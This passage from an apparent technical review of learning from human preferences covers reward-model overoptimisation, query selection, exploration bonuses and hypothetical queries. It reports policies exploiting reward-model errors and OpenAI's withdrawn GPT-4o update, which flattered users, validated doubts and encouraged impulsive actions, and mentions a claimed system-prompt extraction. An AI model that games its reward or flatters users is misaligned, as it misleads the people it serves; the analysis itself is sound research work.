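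With 100 comparisons on a simulated walking task, QPA reached an average true return of 803, against 389 for PEBBLE and 949 for an agent trained on the true reward. It also did better than PEBBLE on the other five movement tasks. On three tasks with doors and drawers, its success rate was 5 to 7 percentage points higher, a small difference compared with the variation between the five runs. Hu and colleagues also tested PEBBLE with only its selection rule changed on three of the movement tasks. They still found a considerable improvement, so QPA's other two changes don't account for the whole result.

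Hu and colleagues then tested what they call exploration in the choice of queries. They took 20% or 50% of the questions from the entire replay buffer, instead of taking them all from recent trajectories, and performance on the movement tasks declined. But every clip in the buffer shows something the agent has already done, often under an earlier and clumsier policy, so none of the questions was about an unvisited state. The result is a reason not to ask about old behaviour, but it leaves open whether asking about unvisited states would help. The agent did explore in another way, because its learning algorithm rewards variety in its actions, and Hu and colleagues found that this variety mattered for performance.

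They support their rule with an error bound. Let $\epsilon$ be the average reward error over the states and actions of the current policy, $\alpha$ the average error the learning algorithm makes in estimating future reward from the learned reward, and $\gamma$ the discount on later rewards. The average error in the estimated future return is then at most

$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}+\alpha$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, an average reward error of 0.01 adds at most 1 to the error in the return. Every average in this bound is over what the current policy does, so the bound doesn't limit the error for a policy that visits other states, including the next policy in the same training run if it changes much.

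Hu and colleagues' measure of success has the same limit, because it is the true return of the policy trained alongside the reward model. They did not freeze the reward model and train a fresh policy on it. McKinney and colleagues suspected that a shortage of comparisons between poor clips made their HalfCheetah rewards less useful to fresh policies, and Hu's rule leaves out older clips, which tend to be the poor ones. QPA still keeps its early answers, so its reward model has some information about clumsy behaviour, but these experiments don't test whether that is enough for a fresh policy.

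The true return can also be a poor measure of what people want. In the simulated running task, it depends only on forward speed. A program that compared clips by speed ranked a robot lying down but moving forward above one standing still. Agents trained on its answers behaved aggressively and sometimes rolled over. When two people answered 100 comparisons instead, the agent moved more naturally, and QPA again learned more from the answers than PEBBLE did.

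The learning curves also show how much QPA relies on further questions. On two tasks with a four-legged robot, it learned faster at first than an agent trained on the true reward, but its progress stalled after the questions stopped.

### Repeated rounds with a language model

Developers of language models usually ask the overseer about the current policy's outputs in rounds. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied how far this reduces overoptimisation. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the human overseer. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models trained on the overseer's answers had 70 or 160 million.

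In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the overseer compared them. A new reward model was trained on the comparisons, and the policy was trained against it for 6,000 steps. The KL penalty was very weak ($\beta=0.0001$), so it did little to stop the policy from exploiting the reward model's errors.

In the first round, the true score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting model passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept a positive score at that distance, even when their reward model was trained only on the newest 1,000 comparisons. The first reward model was also trained on 1,000 comparisons, so a larger dataset can't explain the improvement. This is good evidence that asking about the current policy's behaviour helps.

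Pooling the comparisons from every round worked best, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. But by the fourth round, the pooled dataset was four times its original size. Sampling from all rounds while keeping the dataset at its original size did only slightly better than using the newest comparisons alone, so most of the advantage seems to come from having more comparisons.

The most robust design also restarted the policy from the same original model in every round, so each new reward model had to guide a policy through all of training. This resembles a relearning test, but a limited one because every policy started with the same weights and trained with the same algorithm.

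The gains faded after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four, whatever the design. In each round, the reward model's scores diverged from the overseer's again when the policy moved far from the responses in the training data. New comparisons extend the region where the reward model is accurate, but further optimisation can take the policy outside it.

Wolf and colleagues also found that correcting the reward model does not always repair the policy. When they continued training the latest policy instead of restarting it, the policy overoptimised again in the second round and didn't recover, with its average true score at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. They attribute this to the policy's responses becoming less varied, which left the learning algorithm little to learn from. Starting from a blend of earlier and later policies helped on average, but the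 worst runs still didn't recover.

The harm before correction can thus include damage to the policy itself. A developer who keeps the original model can undo that damage by retraining from it, but this won't reverse anything the policy did while people were using it.

These experiments used small models, an overseer whose preferences never changed, and a fixed set of instructions, so the results don't show how the reward model would handle an unfamiliar kind of request.

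### Reweighting the answers already given

Ackermann and colleagues avoid the cost of new answers by reweighting old comparisons towards the current policy's behaviour, a method they call off-policy corrected reward modelling. If $\ell_i$ is the penalty for the reward model's error on comparison $i$, between responses $y_i$ and $y'_i$ to prompt $x_i$, training minimises

$$\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x_i)\,\pi(y'_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(y_i\mid x_i)\,\pi_0(y'_i\mid x_i)}$$

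Here $\pi$ is the current policy and $\pi_0$ is the model that wrote the responses. If $\pi$ is three times as likely as $\pi_0$ to write each of the two responses, the comparison counts nine times as much. With enough data, this gives the reward model that would best fit comparisons of the current policy's responses, even though nobody has made those comparisons.

Reweighting can't account for a response that appears in none of the old comparisons, because this sum has no term for it. In theory, the method requires only that the starting model could have written anything the current policy writes. Language models meet this condition because they give every possible response a probability above zero. But a response to which the starting model gives a probability of one in a trillion will almost certainly be missing from any dataset people could collect.

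Even one relevant answer doesn't help much. Suppose the overseer has rated 5,000 evenings one at a time, and exactly one of them involved the lit stove. The current policy lights the stove on 69% of evenings, up from one in 10,000. The stove evening then gets a weight of 6,900, while the other 4,999 get about 0.31 each. That one answer makes up 82% of the total weight, and if it is a mistake, the reward model learns the mistake. Ackermann and colleagues' error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight and shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so a weight 1,000 times larger requires a million times as many comparisons to keep the same bound.

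In practice, they flatten the weights to avoid large ones. In their language-model experiments, they raised each weight to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into 1.014, and a further adjustment reduces it again. The correction was therefore much weaker than the one the theory describes.

They still report clear gains. With a one-billion-parameter policy, a simulated overseer preferred the policy's summaries to reference summaries 73.6% of the time, up from 62.9% under ordinary training. But their method also changes the KL penalty to measure distance from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a separate comparison with one run per method, ordinary training reached 59.6%, and changing the penalty alone raised this to 67.5%. Adding one reweighted reward model raised it to 68.6%, and adding a second raised it to 71.7%. Most of the gain in that comparison thus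 came from letting the policy move further, and reweighting seems to have contributed less.

### Why coverage can improve from round to round

A coverage coefficient for a fixed dataset stays the same however long the policy trains. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses how coverage changes when each batch comes from the latest policy. It studies an online form of DPO, in which the policy learns directly from each new batch of comparisons.

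Let $r$ be the distance between the policy's weights and those of the target, which is the best policy under the KL penalty. Let $C(r)$ be the worst coverage coefficient of any policy within that distance. After a round with $n$ comparisons, the new distance $r'$ satisfies, with high probability,

$$r'^2\;\le\;\frac{A\,C(r)}{n}$$

where $A$ collects the other terms, which hardly change from round to round. A policy closer to the target produces more informative responses, which bring the next policy closer still. Kim and colleagues call this the coverage improvement principle.

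The value of $C(r)$ is provably never more than $e^{2r}$. Suppose, for example, that it equals that limit, $A/n$ is 0.0025 and the starting distance is 3.

| Round | Distance before | Coverage coefficient | Largest distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 403 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 7.4 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 1.3 | 0.057 |
| 4 | 0.057 | 1.1 | 0.053 |

If all four batches came from the starting policy, the same formula would allow a distance of 0.50. Reaching 0.053 that way would take about 360 batches. Kim and colleagues prove a general version of this advantage for online learning. To reach an error of $\varepsilon$, an offline learner may need a number of comparisons proportional to the starting coverage coefficient times $1/\varepsilon^2$. For an online learner, that coefficient is multiplied only by a logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$, and a separate $1/\varepsilon^2$ term doesn't depend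 on starting coverage.

If each batch in the example were sixteen times smaller, however, the bound after the first round would be 4.0, farther than the starting distance of 3. The theorem therefore requires batches larger than a threshold that grows with the starting coverage coefficient. The first batch still comes from the starting policy, and Kim and colleagues accept the need for a large first batch as unavoidable for anyone who samples from that policy. If the relevant behaviour has a one-in-a-trillion chance of appearing, the loop may never begin to improve.

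Several other assumptions exclude the hardest cases. The prompts come from one fixed distribution, which leaves out new kinds of prompt. The policy depends on known features through a set of weights, and some setting of those weights matches the target exactly. The overseer's answers follow the Bradley-Terry model. If the overseer has the wrong preferences, the policy converges to those instead.

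The target policy must also vary in every feature, so that its own behaviour keeps testing every weight. The bound gets worse as this variation shrinks. A good vacuum cleaner that almost never enters the study provides almost no evidence about the study, even after many rounds. (A milder assumption restricts how coverage changes with distance from the target.)

Kim and colleagues also propose a remedy for poor starting coverage. Half of each batch comes from the current policy, and the other half comes from a fixed mixture of prompts and responses chosen to test every feature. Two rounds are then enough, and the required number of comparisons no longer depends on the starting coverage or on how much the target policy varies. The designers must still know the features, and they must compute a suitable mix of responses for every prompt.

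Their experiments fit the theory, although reward models again supplied the answers. In a summarisation task, online DPO kept improving over five rounds, while the offline version began to stall or decline after its first pass through the data. Only the online version received new answers after the first round, so the number of answers may explain part of the difference. In a chatbot experiment with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, three online rounds raised the length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 32.0% to 45.4%, compared with 41.3% after three offline passes.

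### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model tried too hard to please users, not only by flattering them but also by validating their doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions.

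The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from its monitoring that something was wrong. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Observing the deployed policy led to a correction within days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account, says 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, so even a few days could expose a great many people. Neither account estimates how many people the update harmed.

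Some of the evidence suggests that the answers themselves were wrong. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses, which OpenAI acknowledges can favour agreeable replies. Before the release, the company also gave the new model to a small number of users, and the results suggested that they liked it. This was a form of on-policy query, because the users were judging the new policy's own behaviour. If the true reward is what a fully informed overseer would say, their approval, which supported the release, was misleading. More questions of the same kind would probably have produced more approval.

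Other details suggest a gap in the questions. OpenAI's release tests did not include an evaluation for sycophancy, and the company had not explicitly asked its expert testers to look for it. Some of them felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results. It also says that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier, so older questions may have covered such conversations poorly. In its shorter account, OpenAI says it focused too much on short-term feedback and did not give enough weight to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A rating of one reply can't measure the effect of a month of flattery.

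A third possibility is that the main problem was how the reward signals were weighted, rather than the questions or the answers. OpenAI believes that the combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. If so, one part of the reward already penalised the behaviour, but the company gave it too little influence. The system prompt may also have contributed. Fortune (2025) reported an unverified claim by a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator, who said he had extracted the prompts from before and after the withdrawal and found changes that could explain the flattery. OpenAI's own prompt change on Sunday shows that it expected instructions to affect the behaviour, but not that they had caused it.

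The evidence doesn't establish whether the update's reward was wrong mainly because some questions were never asked or because the answers were wrong. The clearest evidence is the user test, which does show misleading answers about the policy's current behaviour. But OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says only that each change may have played a part. Settling the question would require knowing how each reward signal scored the sycophantic replies and whether similar replies had appeared in that signal's training data, but OpenAI reports neither in its two accounts.

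## Exploring in order to ask better questions

Questions about the current policy can't cover a room the robot never enters. Exploration methods send the robot to new places, or have a chatbot write different responses, so that the overseer has something new to judge. The behaviour they try may turn out to be useless or harmful, so it matters how a method chooses what to explore.

### Three reasons to visit a room

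Suppose the robot vacuum cleaner moves to a larger flat, where it spends most evenings in the living room. The overseer has rated many of those evenings, and they are worth 5 points each. For each of three other rooms, two possible rewards fit the overseer's answers equally well:

| Room | Evenings the robot has spent there | Possible rewards per evening |
|---|---|---|
| Cellar | 0 | 1.9 or 2.1 |
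| Bathroom | 40 | −8 or 0 |
| Bedroom | 40 | 3 or 6 |

A method that tries to visit as many different states as possible sends the robot to the cellar. One that looks for the most uncertain reward picks the bathroom, where wet tiles might ruin the motor. But no answer about the bathroom would change what the robot should do, because the bathroom is worth at most 0 points and the living room is worth 5. A method that looks for answers that could change the best policy therefore picks the bedroom. The bedroom has an even chance of being worth 6 points, in which case the robot would gain 1 point an evening by moving there. So asking about the bedroom is worth 0.5 points an evening on average, and asking about the cellar or the bathroom is worth nothing.

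That calculation assumes the living room stays available. If the manufacturer reuses the reward model in a flat where every other room is worth −2, the answer about the bathroom becomes valuable. The calculation also assumes the true reward is among the possibilities in the table. If the cellar is really worth 9 points, only a method that visits new places for their own sake will reveal it.

Many algorithms explore optimistically. They score each option by the highest reward that fits the overseer's answers and choose the option with the highest score, which here is the bedroom. If that score is wrong, visiting the bedroom produces the evidence that corrects it.

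### A bonus for disagreement

Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, turned ensemble disagreement into a reward for the policy. Christiano and colleagues had used disagreement only to choose among clips the policy had already produced. In the newer method, RUNE, the policy trains on

$$r_{\text{mean}}(s,a)+\beta_t\,r_{\text{std}}(s,a)$$

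where the two terms are the mean and standard deviation of the predictions of three reward models. (Here $\beta_t$ is the weight of the bonus, not the strength of the KL penalty.)

The weight determines which kind of exploration the formula produces. In the larger flat, the bedroom has a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and the bathroom has a mean of −4 and a standard deviation of 4. The robot stays in the living room if the weight is below 1/3, goes to the bedroom if it is between 1/3 and 3.4, and goes to the bathroom if it is above 3.4. Liang and colleagues started with a weight of 0.05 and kept each predicted reward between −1 and 1, so the bonus was at most about 0.05 points per step. A bonus that small leads the policy to explore only behaviour that already looks nearly as good as the best found so far.

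They added RUNE to PEBBLE and tested it on simulated robot-arm tasks, with a program that compared clips without mistakes. Some of the success rates at the end of training were:

| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 5,000 | 94% | 99% |
| Sweep an object into a hole | 10,000 | 80% | 100% |
| Unlock a door | 2,500 | 64% | 80% |
| Close a door | 500 | 80% | 100% |

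These are averages over five runs. For sweeping and for closing the door, PEBBLE's standard deviation was 40 percentage points, which is what four perfect runs and one complete failure would give. RUNE's 20-point gain on each of these tasks may therefore come from a single run. The pattern across tasks is more convincing, since RUNE did at least as well as PEBBLE in every comparison of final success rates.

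Liang and colleagues also tried three bonuses for novelty in the environment, such as one for reaching states far from those already visited. All three helped PEBBLE learn faster, but RUNE helped more. On a door-opening task, RUNE's learned reward was also closer to the true one, as measured by EPIC distance. They computed this distance on states that a random policy reached, so the result is some evidence of better rewards away from the trained policy. But random motion seldom opens a door, so the result is little evidence about states that require skill.

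RUNE has two weaknesses when the robot can reach some states only later in training. A policy learns about a bonus by receiving it, so a robot that has never turned the workshop key has never received the bonus for exploring inside. The bonus's weight also shrinks on a fixed schedule. At one of the decay rates that Liang and colleagues tried, less than 1% of the bonus remains after 50,000 training steps. If the robot learns to turn keys after that, it gets almost no bonus for exploring the workshop.

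### Covering every direction before asking anyone

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate exploration from questioning. Their algorithm, REGIME, gathers all the behaviour it needs before a person answers anything:

1. The agent explores until it has a model of how its actions change the environment. The model must be accurate, on average, for every policy the designers might later consider.
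2. The algorithm uses this model to predict each policy's average features, and picks the two policies whose features differ most in directions that earlier pairs have covered badly.
3. It adds that difference to a record of what it has covered and repeats the choice until it has enough pairs.
4. The agent runs each pair of policies in the real environment, which gives two trajectories to compare.
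5. The overseer compares all the pairs. The algorithm fits a reward to the answers by maximum likelihood and computes the best policy for it.

The record is a matrix like the $\Sigma$ of Zhu and colleagues, with a small constant added so that it always has an inverse. Each new pair maximises

$$\big\lVert\Sigma^{-1/2}(\phi_{\pi}-\phi_{\pi'})\big\rVert$$

In the example of the four actions and the unlucky answer, nearly every question compared vacuuming the study with driving around it, so only one answer gave any information about the jigsaw. REGIME would first compare vacuuming the study with waiting in the living room, because they differ in both features. It would then compare driving around the study with vacuuming the living room, which tests the two features in the opposite combination, and alternate between these pairs from then on. Every answer would then give information about the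 study, and with 500 comparisons the coverage coefficient for vacuuming the study would fall from 22.4 to about 1.4.

The same procedure covers all the allowed policies at once, which was impractical with probability ratios. REGIME can do this because it assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, so an answer about one policy also informs the rewards of others. Zhan and colleagues prove that the final policy's regret is at most $\varepsilon$, with high probability, after a number of comparisons on the order of

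$$\frac{\kappa^2d^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

This leaves out logarithms and factors that depend on the trajectory length and the size of the features and weights. The number $\kappa$ grows exponentially with the highest possible return, like the constants in Zhu and colleagues' bound.

An earlier algorithm by Pacchiano and colleagues requires a human comparison for each new pair of trajectories the agent gathers. Its bound on human answers includes an added term for learning the environment, which grows with the square of the number of states. For 1,000 states, 4 actions, 10 features and $\kappa=10$, ignoring factors common to both bounds, the earlier algorithm's bound is about 40 million answers and REGIME's is 10,000. REGIME still needs the larger number of trajectories, but people don't have to judge most of them. These figures are guarantees, so the difference in practice could be much smaller.

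Zhan and colleagues reduce the exponential factor by asking the overseer to compare two single actions in the same state, assuming the best possible behaviour afterwards. A wrong turn in the hall may delay the robot by only a few seconds if it can turn back, so the two options usually differ by much less than two whole evenings could. However, the overseer has to know what the best behaviour afterwards would be.

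In principle, REGIME covers states that become reachable later better than any method that follows the policy. If the designers allow policies that turn keys, the agent must learn about the workshop before questioning begins. But the theorem assumes a procedure that can explore this thoroughly, and finding the key-turning behaviour may be the hardest part of the task. REGIME also depends on its assumption about features. If no feature distinguishes a half-glued chair from a finished one, REGIME has no direction to cover, and the agent can't learn the difference from the overseer's answers.

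### Comparisons that could improve the policy

REGIME would explore the bathroom as well as the bedroom, because it covers differences between policies, even those that don't matter for the best policy. In *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Gen Li and Yuling Yan tried to aim comparisons for language models at the differences that do matter. They start from a flaw in earlier optimistic methods.

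One such method, VPO, looks for rewards that fit the comparisons well and under which some policy would score much higher than a fixed reference policy. It then trains a policy on those rewards and asks the overseer to compare two of the new policy's responses. Suppose a prompt has one good answer, worth 1 point, and two bad ones, worth 0. The initial policy chooses among them at random, and the reference policy usually gives the good answer. There is a 4/9 chance that the first comparison contains only bad answers.

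VPO's data still doesn't show how the bad answers compare with the good one, so its optimistic reward estimate rates them much higher. VPO trains the policy to give the bad answers, and the overseer then compares them with each other, which can't correct the estimate. If the highest possible reward is 1 and the KL penalty has strength 0.1, the new policy gives the good answer at most once in about 22,000 responses. Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 16%, the policy then stays at least half a point below the best for about 11,000 rounds. With a penalty of 0.02, a value they report for InstructGPT, the same formula gives more than $10^{21}$ rounds.

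The obvious repair of comparing each new response with one from the starting model, as XPO and SELM do, also fails if the starting model is bad enough. Suppose the starting model almost always gives a terrible answer, while two much better answers differ by 2 points. Both keep beating the terrible one, so the overseer learns nothing about which of the two is better. Li and Yan prove that this can also continue for exponentially many rounds.

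The algorithm draws one response from the previous policy and one from the new one. It also measures predicted improvement relative to the latest policy, so the baseline changes as training proceeds. In the larger flat, this would mean comparing an evening in the bedroom with one in the living room, which is the comparison that could change where the robot goes.

Over $T$ rounds with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, they bound the total regret by a quantity that grows as

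$$T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$$

The average regret per round therefore shrinks as $T^{-1/(\beta+2)}$. Cutting the average tenfold takes 100 times as many rounds without a penalty ($\beta = 0$) and 1,000 times as many with a penalty of $\beta = 1$. Earlier methods have bounds that improve faster with $T$ but contain factors exponential in the highest reward divided by $\beta$. Li and Yan replace these with polynomial factors and conjecture that the slower improvement is unavoidable.

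Their proof covers a single prompt with a fixed list of possible answers, and the bound grows at least as fast as the square of the number of answers. The list of possible 100-word answers is far too long for the guarantee to be useful. The result is therefore better evidence about which pairs to compare than about how many comparisons a chatbot needs.

### A bonus from past comparisons

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, built a bonus that works with full-sized language models. Their method, DEPO, represents each response by the internal activations of a frozen copy of the starting model, averaged over the response and compressed to 512 numbers. If $\psi$ is the difference between two responses in this representation and $V$ a matrix that accumulates past differences, the bonus is

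$$b=c\,\sqrt{\psi^{\top}V^{-1}\psi}$$

where $c$ sets its size. This is the same kind of quantity that pessimism subtracts from a score, but DEPO adds it.

Zhang and colleagues worry that a few unlucky comparisons can make a policy abandon a promising kind of response before the overseer has seen enough of it. To prevent this, DEPO adds a term to online DPO that pushes up the probability of responses the model has sampled. The push is proportional to the slope of the S-shaped Bradley-Terry curve at the response's score in this term, and the curve is steepest at zero. If training has suppressed a response to a score of −2, the slope is 0.105. A bonus of 1 raises the score to −1, where the slope is 0.197, so the push nearly doubles. DEPO can therefore keep an unusual response from disappearing, but only if the model has already sampled it.

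In the main experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained for three rounds with a reward model as the overseer. In a separate coding experiment, a program made comparisons by running tests, and a 7-billion-parameter model learned from those comparisons. XPO and POPO are earlier methods with exploration bonuses.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 score | Win rate on prompts like those in training | Medium coding problems solved |
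|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO, no bonus | 36.1% | 72.5% | 14.5% |
| XPO | 38.2% | 72.9% | 15.2% |
| POPO | 40.1% | 73.2% | 15.0% |
| DEPO | 41.6% | 74.1% | 18.8% |

DEPO's comparisons were also more varied. The ten most common directions in the representation accounted for 59% of the variation between compared responses, against 69% for plain online DPO.

DEPO's gains depend on the weight given to its exploration bonus. At the best weight, its win rate on a general set of prompts was 92.8%, against 91.2% for plain online DPO, which has no bonus. Doubling the weight lowered the win rate to 89.6%, and cutting the weight to a tenth lowered it to 90.2%, both below plain online DPO. On a test of difficult science questions, all the methods lost accuracy in the second round. Zhang and colleagues suggest that exploration can hurt performance in the short term, but plain online DPO lost the most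 accuracy, so the bonus is not an obvious cause.

They also tested which responses to pair. Taking both responses from the current policy gave a final win rate of 92.5%, while pairing the previous policy with the starting model gave 91.7% and a much lower average reward. This is consistent with Li and Yan's warning about easy comparisons against a weak starting model, but the experiment didn't test Li and Yan's rule, which pairs the previous policy with the new one.

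The theoretical support for DEPO is weaker than it looks. In the general case, the part of the regret bound due to exploration grows as $d\sqrt T$, for $d$ features and $T$ rounds. Zhang and colleagues give a separate bound for tasks whose comparisons vary in every direction by at least $\gamma$. It is about $\sqrt{dT/\gamma}$, plus a term that doesn't grow with $T$. But they also assume that each difference $\psi$ has length at most 1, so the variation across all $d$ directions adds up to at most 1, and $\gamma$ can't exceed $1/d$. The separate bound is therefore at least about $d\sqrt T$, and it can improve on the general one only by constant and logarithmic factors.

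### Whether language models need a bonus at all

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that an algorithm can learn efficiently without any exploration bonus. In each round, the overseer compares a response from the current policy with one from the starting model. The algorithm then fits a reward to all the answers and moves to the best policy for that estimated reward. Its total regret over $T$ rounds grows only as the logarithm of $T$.

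The KL penalty does the work in this proof. As with the lit stove, the best policy multiplies each old probability by $e^{R/\beta}$ and rescales. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then whatever the reward turns out to be, the best policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$e^{-1/\beta}\;\le\;\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\;\le\;e^{1/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. Samples from the starting model therefore cover every policy that could turn out to be best, and the algorithm doesn't need to seek out uncertain responses. Without the penalty, the best policy might always give a response that the starting model almost never writes, and the ratio would have no limit.

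The regret bound contains the factor $e^{1/\beta}$, which Wu and colleagues accept in order to do without the bonus. This factor is about 2.7 at $\beta=1$, 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$, and $5\times10^{21}$ at $\beta=0.02$. In their simulations, which used $\beta=1$, six possible actions and five features, greedy sampling performed similarly to optimism, with slightly higher total regret. This supports the theorem where the penalty is strong, but it doesn't show that a bonus is unnecessary at the weak penalties common in practice.

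The disagreement with Li and Yan is therefore smaller than it first appears. Wu and colleagues show that regret eventually grows slowly, but only after a number of rounds that may be exponential in $1/\beta$. An algorithm guaranteed slow growth only after $10^{21}$ rounds could still do badly for as long as anyone trains it. Li and Yan are trying to avoid that wait.

The theorem covers one prompt and one response at a time, with prompts from a fixed distribution. No action leads to a new state, so the theorem has limited relevance to states the robot reaches through its earlier actions. One could treat a whole evening of housework as a single response, and the inequality would then apply to the workshop. If the starting robot enters the workshop on one evening in a trillion, the best policy with $\beta=0.1$ enters it on at most about one in 45 million. Because the penalty almost always keeps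 this policy out of the workshop, the algorithm can succeed without learning what the overseer thinks of the half-glued chair.

That protection depends on keeping the same starting policy. If developers train in three stages and measure the penalty from the latest policy each time, a behaviour can become 22,000 times more likely at each stage, or about $10^{13}$ times in all. A one-in-a-trillion behaviour could then become routine. A new gripper can also let a robot do things it could not do before, which makes the ratio of new to old probability infinite.

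### Errors on which the ensemble agrees

A bonus for disagreement finds only errors that the reward models don't share. Suppose the household robot's training house has a freezer in the garage, where the robot seldom goes, and all three reward models have learned to reward switching off any appliance running at midnight. They agree about the freezer, so RUNE adds no bonus for going there, and a selection rule based on disagreement won't select clips that show it.

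The reward models in RUNE start from different random weights and see their data in different batches, but they all learn from the same comparisons. If each had an independent 90% chance of learning the midnight rule, all three would learn it 73% of the time. With seven models this would fall to 48%, so a larger ensemble would help somewhat. But models that share their data and design are likely to share a shortcut too, so adding more would probably help less. Liang and colleagues found little difference in how fast the robot learned with ensembles of three, five and seven, although they didn't test for shared errors.

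Ensembles can help in unvisited states where random starting weights largely determine the predictions, because the models tend to disagree there. That is also why averaging five models removed the failures in McKinney and colleagues' two-room world. Questions about the current policy would expose an overestimate that all the models share, though some food would spoil in the process. Such questions seldom reveal that all the models fail to penalise something, and a bonus for disagreement doesn't help with that either.

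Designers can combine disagreement with exploration that doesn't depend on the reward models. PEBBLE trains the robot to visit varied states before the first question, and RUNE keeps this stage. REGIME would test the freezer even though the reward models agree about it, if some feature distinguishes a freezer from a forgotten lamp. But a method that measures novelty in the wrong features will treat the two as the same, so it makes confident errors of its own.

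### Harm during exploration

Exploration in the real world can cause the damage that the overseer's answers were supposed to prevent. REGIME runs all its chosen policies before anyone judges a trajectory. In the four-action example, every pair sends the robot into the study once, because the missing information is there, and the first visit will probably ruin the jigsaw.

Separating exploration from questioning saves the overseer from waiting, but it also prevents the robot from learning during exploration that a state is bad. If the overseer instead answers after each small batch, one bad rating can lower the predicted reward and reduce the disagreement among reward models, which gives the robot less reason to return. RUNE works this way, but the robot still has to visit the state at least once, and even one visit may be harmful if the state involves an unattended flame.

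The objection is weaker for chatbots. An exploratory response does little harm if only the overseer reads it, and the developer can discard it afterwards. Exploration can do more harm when the model can send messages, run programs or buy things, because its actions then have effects outside the conversation.

Simulators and close supervision make exploration by robots less dangerous. Designers can also restrict the policies that REGIME may try, because its guarantee holds for whichever set they allow. If they exclude every policy that lights the stove, the robot causes no stove fires while exploring, and the final policy won't light the stove either. But the overseer still gives no answers about stoves, and that gap matters again as soon as someone allows cooking. Exploring inside a learned model of the environment avoids visiting dangerous states in reality, but the model must accurately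 predict what would happen there.

### Selected questions against random ones

After the policy produces a pool of candidates, the developer must choose which ones to show the overseer. Kaufmann and colleagues distinguish rules that pick the example with the most uncertain prediction from rules that use the whole pool, for instance by estimating how much an answer would change the model. Some whole-pool rules favor typical examples, which avoids wasting questions on oddities but makes the lit stove even less likely to appear.

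The evidence that uncertainty-based selection beats random selection is mixed. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024) reports a large advantage. A reward model trained on 5% of the samples, chosen for uncertainty, was more accurate than one trained on 40% chosen at random. In a direct comparison of the resulting policies, the one based on uncertainty-selected samples won 60% to 40%.

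*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested selection with newer language models and online DPO and found little or no benefit for the same number of comparisons. Its selection rule first kept prompts on which the policy was uncertain, then filtered the response pairs by the difference in their predicted rewards. The small benefit may be because a strong pretrained model already produces varied and relevant responses, which leaves less for a selection rule to improve. Selection by disagreement was similarly disappointing in robotics.

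The negative result comes from testing one selection rule on models with fewer than 70 billion parameters. The rule was inspired by an earlier method that *ActiveDPO* (2025) criticises as a heuristic. ActiveDPO instead derives its measure of uncertainty from the theory of learning from comparisons, and favours responses that differ from those the overseer has already judged. ActiveDPO reports that this works well, and the negative result neither confirms nor refutes that, because it comes from an independent test of a different rule.

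Average accuracy and win rates are also poor measures of whether selection finds rare errors. One extra answer about the lit stove would hardly affect an average over ordinary evenings, even if it prevented a fire. If the stove is left lit on one evening in 10,000, a random sample of 5,000 evenings has a 39% chance of including it. If the developer records 50,000 evenings and a perfect selection rule picks out the lit stove whenever it appears, the chance rises to 99.3%. The same rule would almost never help with a workshop that the robot enters on one evening in a trillion, because 50,000 recorded evenings would almost certainly contain no clip of it.

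## Asking about imagined behaviour

When no recorded clip shows the workshop, a program can generate one for the overseer to judge. This is called a hypothetical query. The program uses a learned simulator, a model that predicts what the robot would see after each action, and the robot never carries out the behaviour in the clip. The overseer can judge clips of the robot handling the half-glued chair before any policy can open the workshop door, and can reject an unattended flame without anyone lighting a stove. Exploring the real house could supply similar clips, but the robot might damage the chair and perhaps set fire to the kitchen.

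A simulator can produce far more clips than anyone could watch. ReQueST, a method from Reddy and colleagues, searches for the few clips whose labels are likely to improve the reward model most.

### How ReQueST composes a question

The method works as follows:

1. The agent moves around the training environment without an overseer and records what happens. Reddy and colleagues used random policies for this, and suggest safe expert demonstrations and records of past failures as alternatives.
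2. A generative model learns from the recordings. One part produces starting scenes, and another predicts the next state from the current state and action.
3. A search composes four clips, one for each of four objectives.
4. The overseer labels every step in the clips as good, unsafe or neutral.
5. The reward model retrains on all the labels so far, and the search composes four new clips. This continues until the overseer is satisfied with what the clips show.
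6. The developers deploy an agent that plans with the same generative model and picks the actions with the highest predicted reward.

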